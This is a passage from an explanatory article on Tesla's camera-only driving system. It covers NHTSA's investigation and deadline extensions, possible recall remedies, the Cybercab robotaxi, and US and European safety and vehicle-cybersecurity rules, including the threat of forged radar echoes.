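Radar could help show when the cameras are blind, even if it never controlled the brakes. If it tracks a car close ahead that the cameras don't detect, that is evidence that they are blind. At the rates given in the previous section, a camera misses 2% of cars in clear air and 95% in dense fog, so one missed car raises the odds of dense fog by a factor of about 48. If the odds start at about 1 to 1,000 and the misses are independent, two missed cars would raise them to just over 2 to 1. An attacker could exploit this check by forging a radar echo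 in clear air, which would make working cameras seem blind.

### What followed the letter

Tesla had until 12 August to reply, and NHTSA warned of penalties of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million. On 5 August the company asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, and the agency agreed the next day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) set a new date of 23 September for the material on "Radar Saves Us", the photon-counting tests, and the tests before and after Tesla removed radar. The requests about the sensors' roles and range kept the August deadline. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE24031-01* (2024) records that Tesla also got more time for part of its first set of answers in 2024.

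The case was still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the agency uses this stage for deeper technical testing and comparison with other manufacturers, then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

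A recall wouldn't necessarily bring radar back. Because the alleged defect concerns detection and warning, Tesla could address it with software that detects poor visibility earlier, slows the car or hands control to the driver sooner. Jalopnik suggests that a recall could in theory require Tesla to switch radar back on in older cars, but that wouldn't help cars built without it. Software may also be unable to fix some faults. Electrek describes condensation forming between the lens and its outer cover, and says that the car sometimes doesn't detect it.

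Restoring an older radar wouldn't prevent every crash into a parked vehicle. Digital Trends reports that a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, in October 2026 and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they hadn't confirmed this. In August 2021, about three months after Tesla began to remove radar, NHTSA had opened an inquiry into Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles. Most of the cars in those crashes probably still used radar. Older cruise-control software often ignores stationary objects, so it can miss a parked police car.

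The warning also works only if someone is there to receive it. Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi that normally has no steering wheel or pedals, began paid rides in Austin in September 2026. A guide for emergency crews, which Tesla filed with NHTSA in a separate case about the car's certification, lists moderate rain, fog and snow among the car's operating conditions, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. The guide describes the conditions Tesla intends the car to drive in, but not how well its cameras work in them. If the cameras degrade, the car must slow down or stop by itself, because no driver can take over.

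### What the safety rules require

Safety rules in the US and Europe generally specify how a car must perform and let the carmaker choose the sensors. NHTSA's 2024 emergency-braking rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to brake for pedestrians in daylight and in darkness. A camera-only car can comply if it passes the tests. Jalopnik, writing after the March 2026 upgrade, still gives 2029 as the year the rule becomes compulsory for light vehicles.

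Under the rule, a car must not brake hard for the gap between two parked cars or for a steel plate lying on the road, which is a strong reflector that can mislead a radar. The car must also tell the driver when an obstructed sensor has reduced the braking system's performance. This is similar to the duty at issue in the Tesla case, but it covers emergency braking, not FSD. NHTSA runs the braking tests in clear air, so a car can pass them without showing that it can brake in fog.

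Euro NCAP's star ratings aren't law, but buyers see them and carmakers design for them. Euro NCAP doesn't prescribe a particular sensor either. The robustness layers in its 2026 tests, described earlier, challenge cameras and radar in different ways.

None of these tests includes an attacker. Deliberate interference falls under UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity, which has applied in the European Union to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A carmaker must run a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess the threats to each vehicle type, take proportionate measures and monitor for attacks after sale. Authorities check these processes before they approve a vehicle. The US has no equivalent approval step, because carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

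An annex to the regulation lists threats that carmakers must consider. They include forged messages, such as fake satellite navigation signals, and tampering with the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. Radar ghosts are similar to both. The listed remedy for forged messages is to verify that they are authentic, which an ordinary radar cannot do. The random phases that Sun and colleagues proposed come closest to doing so. A carmaker could also argue that checking the radar against a camera makes ghosts harmless, which is reasonable in clear air but weak in fog.

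Security has played little visible part in the public dispute over Tesla's radar. Musk's stated reasons for removing it were noise and conflicting readings. The 24 requests in the July letter cover visibility, software and drivers, and the one about "misuse or abuse" refers to driver behaviour. But a false object causes the same problem for fusion software whether it comes from a metal barrier or an attacker's transmitter. A carmaker that removes radar because of false objects also prevents attacks on radar, but leaves the car with only cameras, the sensors that attackers can mislead most cheaply.
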